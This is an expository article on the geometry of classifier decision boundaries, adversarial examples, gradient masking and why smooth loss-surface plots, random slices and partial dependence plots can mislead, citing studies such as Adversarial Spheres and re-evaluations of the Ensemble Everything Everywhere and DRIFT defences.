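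Fawzi and colleagues took two small convolutional networks and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and computed the decision boundary's principal curvatures at the closest boundary point they could find to each image. The large majority were close to zero. Of the few that were clearly positive or negative, more were negative. Paiton and colleagues found a similar skew toward negative curvature. In their sign convention, negative curvature means that the boundary bends away from the image, which fits the observation that it curves around adversarial examples.

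This finding casts doubt on how much the earlier pictures could show. In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues supported their curvature condition with cross-sections through three classifiers, each on a plane containing the direction to the nearest boundary and one random direction. The boundaries looked almost straight, except where two of them met. But a random direction v has nearly equal components along all the principal directions, so κ(v) is close to the average principal curvature. If 50 of 3,071 directions have curvature 3 and the rest are flat, a random cross-section shows a curvature of about 0.05. The picture correctly suggests that most directions are flat, but it doesn't show that 50 of them are curved.

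The directions in which the boundary curves most are partly the same for different images. The later study collected these directions from 100 training images and extracted the 200 that the images shared most strongly. Near new images, the boundary also curved far more along the first of these 200 than along random directions. Noise within the 200-dimensional subspace changed the label much more often than equally strong noise at right angles to it.

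The table gives the share of a vector's length that lies in that subspace for each network. A random vector in 3,072 dimensions should have a share of √(200/3,072), or about 0.25, and the measured share matches.

| Vector | LeNet | NiN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random direction | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial change | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference between two photographs | 0.10 | 0.09 |

In the last row, differences between photographs lie even less in the sensitive subspace than random directions do. A plane through three photographs therefore seems to include less of the changes that most easily alter the label than a random plane would. The subspace is only part of the explanation, because for LeNet about 59 per cent of the squared length of an adversarial change lies outside it (1 − 0.64² ≈ 0.59).

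Paiton and colleagues dispute several older curvature formulas. The 2018 study computes principal curvatures by multiplying H on both sides by P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, which removes the direction across the boundary only if the gradient has length one. When Paiton and colleagues tested the same formula, as printed in a later thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli, on spheres with known curvature, the average error reached 150,000 where the correct value was 0.1. A version with a normalised gradient also did badly in their table, but its errors are exactly what one extra value of zero among otherwise correct values would produce. The older result is therefore probably sound if the program normalised the gradient, but the printed formula doesn't show whether it did.

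### Fifty directions around one photograph

Paiton and colleagues used directions chosen to reach the boundary quickly instead of random ones. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per label, and searched for the smallest change to each image that alters the network's answer. They then searched for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, then for one at right angles to both, and so on. Every altered image had to keep its pixel values between 0 and 1. They stopped at 50 directions per image, and the search found all 50 for every image.

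The researchers compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. They report the accuracy that remains when an attacker can change an image by up to a certain length along one of the first ten directions. The ratio of this accuracy to the accuracy on unaltered images determines how many images in 100 change label within that length.

| Length of change | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 5th | Ordinary, 10th | Adversarial, 1st | Adversarial, 5th | Adversarial, 10th |
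| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 46 | 17 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 92 | 89 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 28 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 85 | 81 |

With ordinary training, a change of 0.25 is enough to cross the boundary for 98 images along the first direction and for 89 along the tenth. The distance to the boundary keeps growing up to the fiftieth direction, but more and more slowly. For this network, a person can see the changes only beyond the fiftieth direction. In a random 50-dimensional subspace, by contrast, the rule from 2016 puts even the nearest boundary point about 7.8 times as far away as the nearest one in any direction.

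To look between the 50 directions, Paiton and colleagues sampled 100 random combinations of them and searched for the boundary along each. The distance to the boundary usually changed smoothly from one direction to the next. Less often, the boundary lay much farther out between two directions than along either of them.

They also measured the boundary's curvature for 50 images, in 10 directions per image, after replacing the ReLUs with a smooth function so that second derivatives exist. The boundary curved more within the subspaces they had found than within random ones. Adversarial training made it flatter as well as farther from the images. A check on a larger network, with only 10 images and 8 directions, gave similar curvature profiles.

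#### How both findings can be true

A decision boundary can be close to an image in many directions and still curve in only a few. A flat boundary shows part of the reason. If its nearest point is at distance m in direction n, it is m/cos θ away along a line at angle θ to n. It is therefore within 2m in every direction less than 60 degrees from n, and these directions span the whole space.

Right angles impose a limit. If orthogonal lines meet one flat boundary at distances d₁, d₂, and so on, then

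(m/d₁)² + (m/d₂)² + … ≤ 1,

since the squared cosines of their angles to n add up to at most one. Fifty orthogonal directions can all reach a flat boundary at 7.1m, but they can't all reach it at 2m.

The search results exceed this limit. In the ordinary network, a typical photograph's first direction reaches the boundary at 0.1 and its next nine reach it within 0.25. If 0.1 is the true nearest distance, the sum is at least 1 + 9 × 0.16, or about 2.4. Either the boundary bends around the photograph or several labels have boundaries nearby, and probably both happen. CIFAR-10 has only nine other labels, so if their boundaries were flat, an exact search of this kind could find at most nine directions, but the search found fifty.

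A modest number of bends is enough to account for all the remaining directions in the search. Suppose the boundary lies 0.1 ahead and curves around the photograph with curvature κ in some direction at right angles to n. A line from the photograph in that direction meets the boundary after roughly √(2 × 0.1/κ), which is 0.25 if κ = 3.2. To get 49 further directions, the boundary needs such a bend in 49 of its 3,071 principal directions, or 1.6 per cent. These would appear as a few outliers in a chart of principal curvatures. They would have little effect on a random subspace, where the flat directions outweigh them, so the difference in curvature between the two kinds of subspace is to be expected.

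#### Whether adversarial examples are isolated

Paiton and colleagues say these results contradict the hypothesis that adversarial examples are isolated, which they trace to Szegedy and colleagues in 2014. "Isolated" can mean several things. If it means that each adversarial example sits in a pocket cut off from the rest of its label's region, the paths from photographs to adversarial examples are evidence against the hypothesis. If it means that adversarial examples are scattered specks around a photograph, the evidence against it is the smooth growth of distance between the 50 directions.

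He and colleagues built adversarial examples designed so that 19 slightly shifted copies of each would also get a wrong label. On CIFAR-10, this requirement raised the average change to the image only from about 0.18 to 0.25. A majority vote over 100 randomly altered copies of each example, about 0.64 away from it, gave the correct label for only 5 per cent of the examples. Most of the images around such an example are therefore adversarial too, at least in random directions.

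Adversarial examples may still be rare. A region that extends in 50 directions can fill a negligible part of a 3,072-dimensional space, just as a sheet of paper fills almost none of a room. This is why adding random noise to an image seldom produces an adversarial example.

#### Limits of the search

The search is greedy, meaning it fixes each direction before looking for the next. A different first choice could lead to a different set, perhaps with shorter distances later. The optimiser may also miss the nearest point, so each distance along the 50 directions is an upper limit on the true distance to the boundary. This does not weaken the claim that nearby boundaries exist in 50 orthogonal directions.

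The claim that the boundary stays close between those directions is less secure. Paiton and colleagues left out every random combination that met the boundary outside the permitted pixel range. This removed up to 60 per cent of the combinations for the ordinary network and up to 40 per cent for the adversarially trained one. Distant boundary points are more likely to fall outside the range, which biases the reported distances downwards.

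The evidence for "large" subspaces close to the boundary is much weaker for handwritten digits than for the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, though the general pattern was similar. For more than 95 per cent of the digit images, the search found fewer than 30 directions. In subspaces of only six dimensions, 90 per cent of the boundary points for the ordinary network lay outside the permitted range.

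### Two spheres with a known answer

With photographs, nobody knows the correct label of every possible image. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, uses a problem in which a formula gives the correct label. The inputs are points in 500 dimensions that lie on one of two spheres centered on the origin, with radii 1 and 1.3. The network must identify which sphere a point is on, and any boundary between the two spheres classifies every point correctly.

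They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points. The network made no errors on 20 million new points, 10 million from each sphere, so its error rate is very probably below 1.5 in 10 million. They then searched for errors by moving a point along its sphere in the direction that most increased the loss. Because the point stays on the sphere, its correct label doesn't change. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error they found was 0.18. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. So nearly every point is much closer to an error than to any other point in a large random sample.

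Three slices through the same network look very different, though each cuts the two spheres in a pair of concentric circles. On a plane spanned by two random directions, the network's decision boundary runs between the circles. If one of the directions instead leads to a severe error, the boundary bulges outwards, and the network assigns some points more than 2 from the origin to the inner sphere with high confidence. On a plane spanned by two such directions, it misclassifies the whole outer circle. A reader who saw only the first slice would think the network separated the spheres perfectly.

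A simpler network shows why the random slice looks right. Its hidden units square their inputs, so after a rotation of the coordinates its decision boundary is the ellipsoid

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1.

The network classifies both spheres perfectly if and only if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. Checking the 500 coefficients is therefore enough to tell whether it makes any errors, with no search or sampling.

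When Gilmer and colleagues gave this network unlimited fresh training points, all 500 coefficients were correct. Trained on only one million points, the network again made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were wrong. The paper's text reports 325 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, while a figure caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. At either rate, no feasible random test would reveal the errors.

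At a random point on the inner sphere, the coefficients that are too large and those that are too small largely cancel. The point's squared length is spread over all 500 coordinates, so the sum on the left is close to the average coefficient, which lies in the permitted range. Along a random direction u, the boundary's distance from the origin depends on Σαᵢuᵢ², which is also nearly the average. If the coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.5, this sum typically varies by only about 0.03, so a random slice shows an almost perfect circle. The ellipsoid sticks out or caves in along particular axes, and a random plane is not closely aligned with any of them.

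Training can produce such shapes. In another run, the network started with all its coefficients in the permitted range and made no classification errors. Further training lowered the average loss, which also falls as confidence on typical points rises, but it pushed coefficients out of the range, and the attack found errors after 1,000 steps. This weakens the objection that a function with a clean plot and errors elsewhere is too contrived for training to produce.

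Gilmer and colleagues also proved that small distances to errors are unavoidable here unless errors are extremely rare. If any model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The best way to keep errors far from other points is to gather them in a single cap around one pole. But in many dimensions almost the whole sphere lies near the equator, and even a cap with one per cent of the area extends almost that far. For d = 500 and μ = 0.01 the limit is 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million raises it only to 0.23.

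The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, which do not fill a sphere evenly. For the MNIST digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers one per cent of the images and is at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors at an average distance of 1.3, about a fifth as far. Geometry alone does not require the network's errors to be this close. Gilmer and colleagues also note that adversarial training has increased robustness without reducing the error rate.

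Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, point to another difference, the number of directions that lead off the data manifold. The spheres have 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, so there is only one such direction at each point. For realistic images, there are probably hundreds or thousands. To be robust, a classifier has to be right throughout a tube around the manifold, and this tube has as many dimensions as the input space. Training examples on the manifold may leave much of the tube unconstrained. A network could then label every realistic image correctly and still have adversarial examples close to all of them.

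## Smooth loss plots as evidence of robustness

Researchers usually test a classifier's robustness by searching for adversarial examples near each test image. They report the robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still labels correctly under this attack. If the search fails, either there is no adversarial example nearby or the search was too weak to find one. People who propose a new defence often try to rule out the second explanation by showing a smooth plot of the loss around one image.

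### The loss around one image

The usual loss for a classifier is the cross-entropy, L(x, y) = −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label y of image x. The loss is 0 when p = 1, about 0.69 when p = 0.5 and about 4.6 when p = 0.01. Wherever the loss is below 0.69, p is more than half, so the network classifies the image correctly.

To draw the surface, a researcher picks two directions d₁ and d₂ in the input space and plots the height

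z(α, β) = L(x + αd₁ + βd₂, y).

This is another slice through the input space, with a height at each point instead of a label.

Most attacks use the gradient of L with respect to the image, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. A single-step attack computes the gradient once and changes the image as much as allowed. A multi-step attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Each input number can usually change only by a limited amount, often 8/255 for CIFAR-10 images with values from 0 to 1. If all 3,072 numbers change by that much, the image moves a distance of about 1.7.

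Gradient masking means that the gradient no longer leads to nearby errors, so an attack that follows it makes the network seem more robust than it is. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) explains this with a diagram. A robust network's decision boundary is further from the image than an undefended network's, while a masked network's boundary is just as close as the undefended network's but the gradient points elsewhere.

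On a smooth surface, the gradient at the image predicts the loss some distance away fairly well, so a failed gradient-based attack is better evidence of robustness than it would be on a rough surface. But smoothness alone doesn't show that a network is robust. When Gomes followed the gradient away from the images in undefended networks, the loss rose quickly and stayed high, and multi-step attacks reduced the networks' accuracy to zero.

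### Training that hides errors

Adversarial training can unintentionally produce masking. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined networks trained on examples from a single-step attack. Training can lower such a network's loss either by making the network robust or by curving the loss surface near each image so that a single step fails to find an adversarial example.

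An adversarially trained version of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, showed signs of gradient masking. A single-step attack on it reached on average 7 per cent of the loss that a multi-step attack found, compared with 19 per cent in the ordinary version. The gradient had not vanished, since its average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary version. Adversarial examples computed on another network, Inception v4, caused an error rate of 36.3 per cent in the trained network, while those computed on the trained network itself caused 26.6 per cent. An attacker who can see the network should do at least as well as one who can't, so the higher error rate from Inception v4's examples is a symptom of masking.

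Tramèr and colleagues also plotted the loss around an image along two directions. The first was the network's own gradient with every entry replaced by its sign, +1 or −1. The second came from the gradient of a different Inception network, whose adversarial examples also fooled the network being plotted. Close to the image, the loss curved so sharply that the gradient was a poor guide to the loss further out. The plot was informative because the second direction led towards errors.

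In a more extreme case from Gomes, a network trained on large single-step changes got 71 per cent of unaltered images right and 88.5 per cent of images altered by the single-step attack, but none of those altered by a multi-step attack of the same size. In masked networks like this, the loss along the gradient rose sharply near the image and then fell again.

### The re-evaluation of an ensemble defence

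In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere". The network receives several copies of an image at different resolutions, with noise and other random changes. Classifiers attached to several of its layers score the labels, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores by rescaling them and taking the third-highest for each label, so a high score from one layer can't determine the answer alone.

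They claimed a robust accuracy of 72 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They also showed pictures in which cat-like features appeared when they started from a blank image and changed it, without limit, to increase the score for "cat". Many robust networks behave this way, so the result suggested that this network's gradients worked normally.

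Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, plotted the loss on a plane through an image. One direction pointed towards an adversarial example, and the other was random and at right angles to it. They drew the surface in three ways:

- With the defence running normally, the surface was full of large spikes. Every evaluation used new random changes, so even neighbouring points could have very different losses.
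- With the same random changes at every point, it was much smoother but still had a marked local minimum, where a gradient search could get stuck.
- With the loss averaged over many random draws, it was smooth on a large scale and kept small spikes.

All three surfaces belong to the same network, which has adversarial examples near most test images. The averaged surface looks better than the first, but averaging makes the network easier to attack because it gives the attacker a usable gradient.

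In a second check, which didn't rely on a plot, Zhang and colleagues retrained the last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack from the original evaluation. The attack found one only 60 per cent of the time, so its failure to find an adversarial example doesn't show that none exists.

They then built stronger attacks. The table gives the accuracy on 100 test images at each stage. AutoAttack is a standard package of four attacks, and each row after it adds to the one before.

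| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Longer gradient search | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Gradients from a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further refinements | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Zhang and colleagues used the released code because the larger networks and their training code were not public, so the AutoAttack figure for CIFAR-10 is lower than the published 72 per cent. With the better of two attacks for each image, robust accuracy fell to 10.9 and 13.6 per cent. The sample of 100 images leaves an uncertainty of about six points either way, which is small compared with the 51-point drop on CIFAR-10.

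The plot showed that there was a problem but was a poor guide to its cause. The spikes came mainly from randomness, yet averaging over random draws lowered the CIFAR-10 figure by only five points, while removing CrossMax from the gradient calculation lowered it by 21. The sizes of these drops depend on the order of the steps, and the later refinements included more averaging. Still, someone who only removed the spikes would have missed much of the problem.

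The cat-like images were misleading too. Robust networks often have gradients that people can interpret, but networks that are not robust can have them too. Zhang and colleagues point out that an earlier defence, ME-Net, failed in the same way.

Attacks can also contain errors. Fort discovered that a bug in an earlier version of the re-evaluation allowed changes larger than the limit. For their corrected gradient attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered images and used a separate program to check them against the original defence.

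### A smooth surface in two random directions

Guesmi and Shafique (2025) use a smooth loss surface to argue that their defence, DRIFT, does not mask gradients. DRIFT places four small filters in front of an existing ImageNet classifier and picks one at random each time the network runs. Training pushes the filters' gradients in different directions, so an attack computed against one filter is less likely to work against the others.

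They plotted the loss around an image along two random directions, on a 41-by-41 grid from −3/255 to 3/255 in each direction. They used the same random filter choices at every grid point and averaged over 128 draws. The surface was nearly a tilted plane, and the loss varied by only 0.00004 to 0.00005. They conclude that, by this test, the defence does not rely on masking.

The smooth plots are weak evidence of robustness. Fixing the random choices and averaging removed most of the spikes in Zhang and colleagues' plots. The plotted area is also tiny. Guesmi and Shafique describe the directions as orthonormal, so each has length one and the corners of the square are only 0.017 from the image. Their attacks may change each of roughly 150,000 input numbers by up to 4/255, which allows a distance of up to 6.1, more than 300 times as far.

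The variation in the loss fits this reading. The median measured gradient length was 1.67. Along a random direction in 150,000 dimensions, the slope is typically about 1.67/√150,000, or 0.004, so the loss should change by about 0.0001 across the square. The reported variation is about half that. At this scale, the plot would be a tilted plane for nearly any network with a gradient of this length. If the slope stayed constant, a permitted change aligned with the gradient could raise the loss by as much as 10.

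#### The other evidence for DRIFT

Guesmi and Shafique also compared the slope calculated from the gradient with the slope measured by taking small steps in ten random directions per image. The median mismatch was between 0.005 and 0.008, which they consider small. But the slope in a random direction is only about 0.004, so the mismatch is at least as large as the slope itself, and the test gives little reason to trust the gradient.

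The attacks are better evidence than the plots. Four networks had a robust accuracy of 48 to 57 per cent against multi-step attacks that were designed for the defence and used five random draws per step. One of these networks had an accuracy of 3.7 per cent when trained without the terms that separate the gradients, so the separation clearly hinders these attacks.

DRIFT could raise measured robustness by removing adversarial examples or by making them harder to find. An experiment in the DRIFT paper's appendix points partly to the second explanation. For one network, robust accuracy fell from 57.62 per cent when the attack used five draws per step to 44.39 per cent with ten and 38.57 per cent with twenty. Accuracy was still falling at twenty draws, and Zhang and colleagues needed about 100 against the ensemble defence before extra draws stopped helping. Because DRIFT has only four filters,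 an evaluator could calculate the average gradient exactly instead of sampling it.

Guesmi and Shafique say that their gradients diverge rather than disappear, and they distinguish this from masking. Zhang and colleagues, however, define a gradient as masked whenever it doesn't usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Gradients that point in different directions may meet that definition even if each is perfectly smooth.

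### Why spikes are better evidence than smoothness

A spike in a loss plot shows that the loss jumps between at least one pair of neighbouring inputs. For the loss to be smooth around an image, it must be smooth in every direction and at every distance up to the limit, and a plot shows only one plane.

Two networks trained by TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, show how useful spikes can be. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained them with identical settings but different random seeds. On CIFAR-100, one scored 24.4 per cent under a ten-step attack and 20.3 per cent under AutoAttack, a stronger test. The other scored 28.7 and 10.4 per cent, so choosing between them by the ten-step attack would have meant picking the worse network.

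The plots showed a jagged loss surface for the second network but not for the first. One axis followed the sign of the gradient, and the other followed a random direction. Li and colleagues supported the picture with numerical measures. One of these was how far an attack stops from a point where no small permitted change would raise the loss. They also found that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced the second network's accuracy to 12.2 per cent, compared with 28.7 per cent under the gradient attack.

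Spikes in a loss plot show that any adversarial examples may be hard to find with gradient search, but only a successful attack shows that the network lacks robustness.

A smooth slice in random directions is much weaker evidence because, as the calculation for a random plane showed, such a slice almost never reaches a nearby decision boundary. *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) plotted slices through one image in random directions and in directions from three attacks. The boundary was far away in the random directions but very close in the attack directions, in some cases within a change of one brightness level out of 255 per pixel.

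The best direction for a plot is therefore one that leads to a known error, as in Zhang and colleagues' figure. But a researcher who has found such an error already knows that the network fails on that image. A researcher whose attacks have all failed doesn't have such a direction, and can only try the network's own gradient or a gradient from another network, as Tramèr and colleagues did.

### Plots of the loss over the weights

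Some papers offer a different plot for the same purpose. They keep the images fixed and change the network's weights:

F(α, β) = L(θ* + αδ + βη).

Here θ* is the list of all trained weights, δ and η are directions in the space of weights, and L is the average loss over a set of images. Hao Li and others popularised these plots in 2018 to study why some networks are easier to train. Doknic and Möller (2022) point out in *FuNNscope* that the plots are slices, since every height is the exact loss at a point on the plane. Many researchers nevertheless call them projections.

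In *MIMIR*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) use smooth loss plots as evidence against gradient masking. Their method first trains a vision transformer to reconstruct clean images from partly hidden adversarial ones, then applies adversarial training. They report that all the models they plotted have smooth loss surfaces, including those trained with an ordinary reconstruction method. They conclude that the gradient "is masked", presumably a slip for "not masked".

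Even with that corrected, the conclusion doesn't follow, because gradient masking concerns how the loss changes with the image, and this plot shows how it changes with the weights. Yu and colleagues compared two networks of the same design, each with about 90 per cent accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Under attack, one network's accuracy fell to 44.71 per cent and the other's to 0.0 per cent. Their loss surfaces showed no obvious difference when plotted over the weights, but looked very different when plotted over the inputs.

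The two kinds of surface do have a connection. In a fully connected first layer,

σ(W(x + δ) + b) = σ(Wx + (b + Wδ)),

where δ is now a change to the image. Changing the image by δ has the same effect as adding Wδ to the biases, so for a single image every input slice also exists among the slices through the weights. But a plot over the weights averages the loss over many images, and a shift that fools one of them may leave the others correct. A random direction among millions of weights will also hardly ever resemble that shift.

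The case for MIMIR's robustness rests on evidence other than loss plots. On ImageNet, its best robust accuracy with ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, was 54.28 per cent under AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack. On CIFAR-10, an attack that also exploited MIMIR's training objective lowered a smaller network's robust accuracy only from 56.63 to 56.31 per cent. Much of the final network's robustness also comes from adversarial training, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the only kind of empirical defence that doesn't end up broken.

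### Any smooth pattern is possible

A slice of the loss over the weights can have almost any shape. Skorokhodov and Burtsev had searched a network's loss surface and found slices that looked like pictures of their choice. In *A Deep Neural Network's Loss Surface Contains Every Low-dimensional Pattern*, Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2019) proved that such slices exist for any smooth pattern T(h₁, …, h_z) with values between 0 and 1. For any dataset and any desired precision, a large enough network has a slice through its weights on which the loss matches T plus a constant to within that precision.

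The proof constructs the slice:

1. Set all the weights in the first layer to zero, so the network ignores its input.
2. Use z of the first layer's biases as the coordinates h₁, …, h_z and set the others to zero. These coordinates are now all that the later layers receive.
3. Choose the later layers' weights so that the output gives the loss T(h) at each h. This is possible because a large enough network can approximate any continuous function.

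For example, suppose half of the correct answers are 0, the other half are 1, and the loss is the squared error. If the network outputs p for every input, the average loss is (p − ½)² + ¼. If the later layers compute p = ½ + √T(h), the loss is T(h) + ¼, which is the desired pattern plus a constant.

The theorem has three conditions. All information in the network must pass through a linear layer at least z units wide. The layers after it must be able to approximate any continuous function. The loss function must be able to reach every value in the pattern, up to a constant, without changing infinitely fast, and standard losses meet this condition. The approximation error shrinks as the network grows.

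A network that ignores its input is useless but perfectly robust, since changing an image never changes its answer. Its loss surface over the weights can still be arbitrarily jagged. The surface also looks the same on test data with the same proportion of each label, because the loss depends on the data only through those proportions.

A second theorem covers networks that do the task. It leaves the rest of the first layer free to carry information about the image and assumes that no two inputs become identical there. The later layers then make every prediction wrong by exactly the amount needed to produce the loss T(h). At the pattern's lowest point, the loss is as close as desired to the best achievable on the training data. Unlike the first theorem, this one doesn't guarantee that the pattern carries over to test data, though Czarnecki and colleagues think it reasonable to expect.

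These theorems prove that slices with such patterns can be constructed. They don't imply that ordinary training produces the patterns or that a random slice would show them. Czarnecki and colleagues give a narrower warning that training a network to have a nicely shaped loss along a few chosen directions might produce that shape without changing how the network responds to its inputs.

### Random slices show average curvature

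Random slices have a different limitation. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, taken here at a point where the gradient is zero. Its eigenvectors, the Hessian directions, are perpendicular to each other, and the curvature along each one equals its eigenvalue. The point is a minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive, and a saddle if some are positive and some negative, because the loss then rises in some directions and falls in others.

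As with decision boundaries, the curvature in a random direction is usually close to the average curvature, which for the loss is the mean of the Hessian's eigenvalues. If 900 eigenvalues are 1 and 100 are −1, the curvature in a random direction averages 0.80, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. A random slice therefore shows a bowl, even though the loss falls in 100 mutually perpendicular directions.

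In *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (2022), Böttcher and Wheeler conclude that random slices generally misrepresent saddles but are useful for estimating average curvature. In one example from *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), where the critical point is known to be a saddle, only about 0.5 per cent of 10,000 random slices showed a saddle.

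Random slices can still give the right impression. Doknic and Möller describe how Hao Li and others compared the most negative and most positive Hessian eigenvalues across their plots and found that the negative ones were very small where the surface looked like a bowl. The calculation is needed because a random slice would look much the same if 100 of 1,000 eigenvalues were strongly negative. Böttcher and Wheeler instead recommend drawing the slice along Hessian directions with large positive and large negative eigenvalues, which makes a saddle easy to see.

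## Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot is designed to show an average, whereas a random slice through a loss surface shows roughly the average curvature even when that isn't the goal. Analysts use the plot to see how a model's prediction depends on an input, mostly for tabular data, where each input has its own meaning, such as a patient's age or a wine's acidity. *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) introduced the plot together with a method that builds a model from many small decision trees, but the plot works for any model with a numerical output, including a neural network.

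### What the curve averages

To get the curve's height at a value x, the analyst sets x₁ to x in all n rows of a table, usually the training data, and averages the model's outputs. If cᵢ stands for the other inputs in row i,

PD(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(x, cᵢ).

At each feature value where the analyst computes the curve, it equals the model's mean output on the n altered rows. The software then joins these points. The *mlr Tutorial* (2016), for a machine-learning package in R, warns that this can make a sudden jump in f look continuous.

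If f is a sum, g(x₁) + h(c), averaging turns h into a constant, so the curve has exactly the shape of g. Friedman writes in *Greedy Function Approximation* that the curve is also a complete description if f is a product, g(x₁)·h(c). The average is then g(x₁) times the mean of h, which has the shape of g as long as the mean of h isn't zero.

A small example shows what happens when it is zero. Let f = x₁x₂, and suppose that x₂ is −1 in half of the rows and +1 in the other half. Then

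PD(x) = ½·(−x) + ½·x = 0

for every x. The plot is a flat line, which is also what an input that the model ignores would produce. Yet raising x₁ by 1 changes every single prediction by 1, downwards in half of the rows and upwards in the other half.

A partial dependence plot with both inputs as axes would show this function completely. But a model with 12 inputs has 66 pairs of inputs, and a flat line gives the analyst no reason to pick the right pair. Friedman knew that the average could hide differences, and suggested computing the function for a few randomly chosen rows and comparing the results with the average curve.

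### One curve per row

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, developed this check into a plot of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. The ICE curve for row i graphs f(x, cᵢ) against x, which gives a one-dimensional slice of f through that observation. The partial dependence curve is the average of all n ICE curves. For f = x₁x₂, with x₂ equal to +1 or −1, the ICE curves are two straight lines through zero with slopes +1 and −1.

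The difference also matters with real data. Goldstein and colleagues trained a flexible tree-based model on data from 156 patients in a depression trial, who had received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. The model predicted patients' depression scores after 15 weeks from the treatment and 37 other facts. The partial dependence plot for treatment was flat, but the ICE curves showed that switching a patient's treatment changed the predicted score by between −3 and +3 points, a spread of almost 20 per cent of the observed range. The model generally predicted better results with therapy for married patients and with paroxetine for unmarried ones.

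This establishes that the fitted model treats patients differently. Real patients may not differ in this way, because a flexible model trained on 156 people can fit patterns that are only noise. To test this, Goldstein and colleagues used a line-up, a form of null comparison:

1. Fit a model in which the treatment has the same effect on everyone.
2. Use it to generate 19 artificial datasets, and train the flexible model on each.
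3. Hide the real ICE plot among the 19 artificial ones and ask a viewer to find the odd one out.

If the treatment had the same effect on everyone, the viewer would pick the real plot only one time in 20. For the depression trial, Goldstein and colleagues judged the real plot clearly identifiable. They ran the same test on a small neural network that predicts tasters' scores for about 5,000 white wines. The real plot for pH was easy to confuse with one of the artificial plots, so they found only modest evidence that the effect of pH depends on the wine's other properties.

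ICE curves show that slopes differ but not which other input is responsible. Goldstein and colleagues colour the curves by a second input, which works for the function x₁x₂ but not for x₁x₂x₃, whose slope in x₁ is x₂x₃. If x₂ and x₃ are each −1 or +1, independently and equally often, colouring by either one gives rising and falling lines in both colours. The plot for x₁ also doesn't show interactions between x₂ and x₃ that don't involve x₁.

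Many curves on one plot can also hide each other. When Torsney-Weir and colleagues drew 500 slices of a five-dimensional test function, it was hard to see whether the individual curves were bowl-shaped or whether some rose and others fell. Clustering the curves revealed a rising group, a falling group and a third group with very low values.

### Combinations that never occur

A second problem with both plots is that they change one input and leave the others as they were, which can produce combinations absent from the data. In the wine example, the average curve rises with pH. For many low-alcohol wines, the predicted score falls at first and then rises, but none of these wines has a pH in the range where the score rises. Goldstein and colleagues could see this because they marked each ICE curve with a dot at the wine's actual pH. A partial dependence plot has no such dots and averages the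 unsupported parts of the curves with the rest.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy. Methods like partial dependence plots evaluate the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The model returns a number for a pregnant man, but no training example constrained it.

Hooker and Mentch argue that the plots mislead when the inputs are correlated and the model is flexible. Neither condition is enough alone. In a linear model, f = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, the partial dependence curve for x₁ is a line with slope β₁, however strongly the inputs are correlated. A flexible model has no fixed form, so its behaviour far from the data depends on the details of the learning method.

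One simulation study trained 100 random forests, which average many decision trees, and 100 neural networks with 20 hidden units. In the simulated data, the output was x₁ plus a little noise and x₂ had no effect, but x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9. The forests' predictions depended on x₁ alone where there were data, as they should, but also depended on x₂ away from the data. The networks' main fault was that their predictions away from the data varied much more from one network to another. Drawing the partial dependence curve for several training runs is therefore a useful check for a neural network, although runs that agree could all be wrong in the same way.

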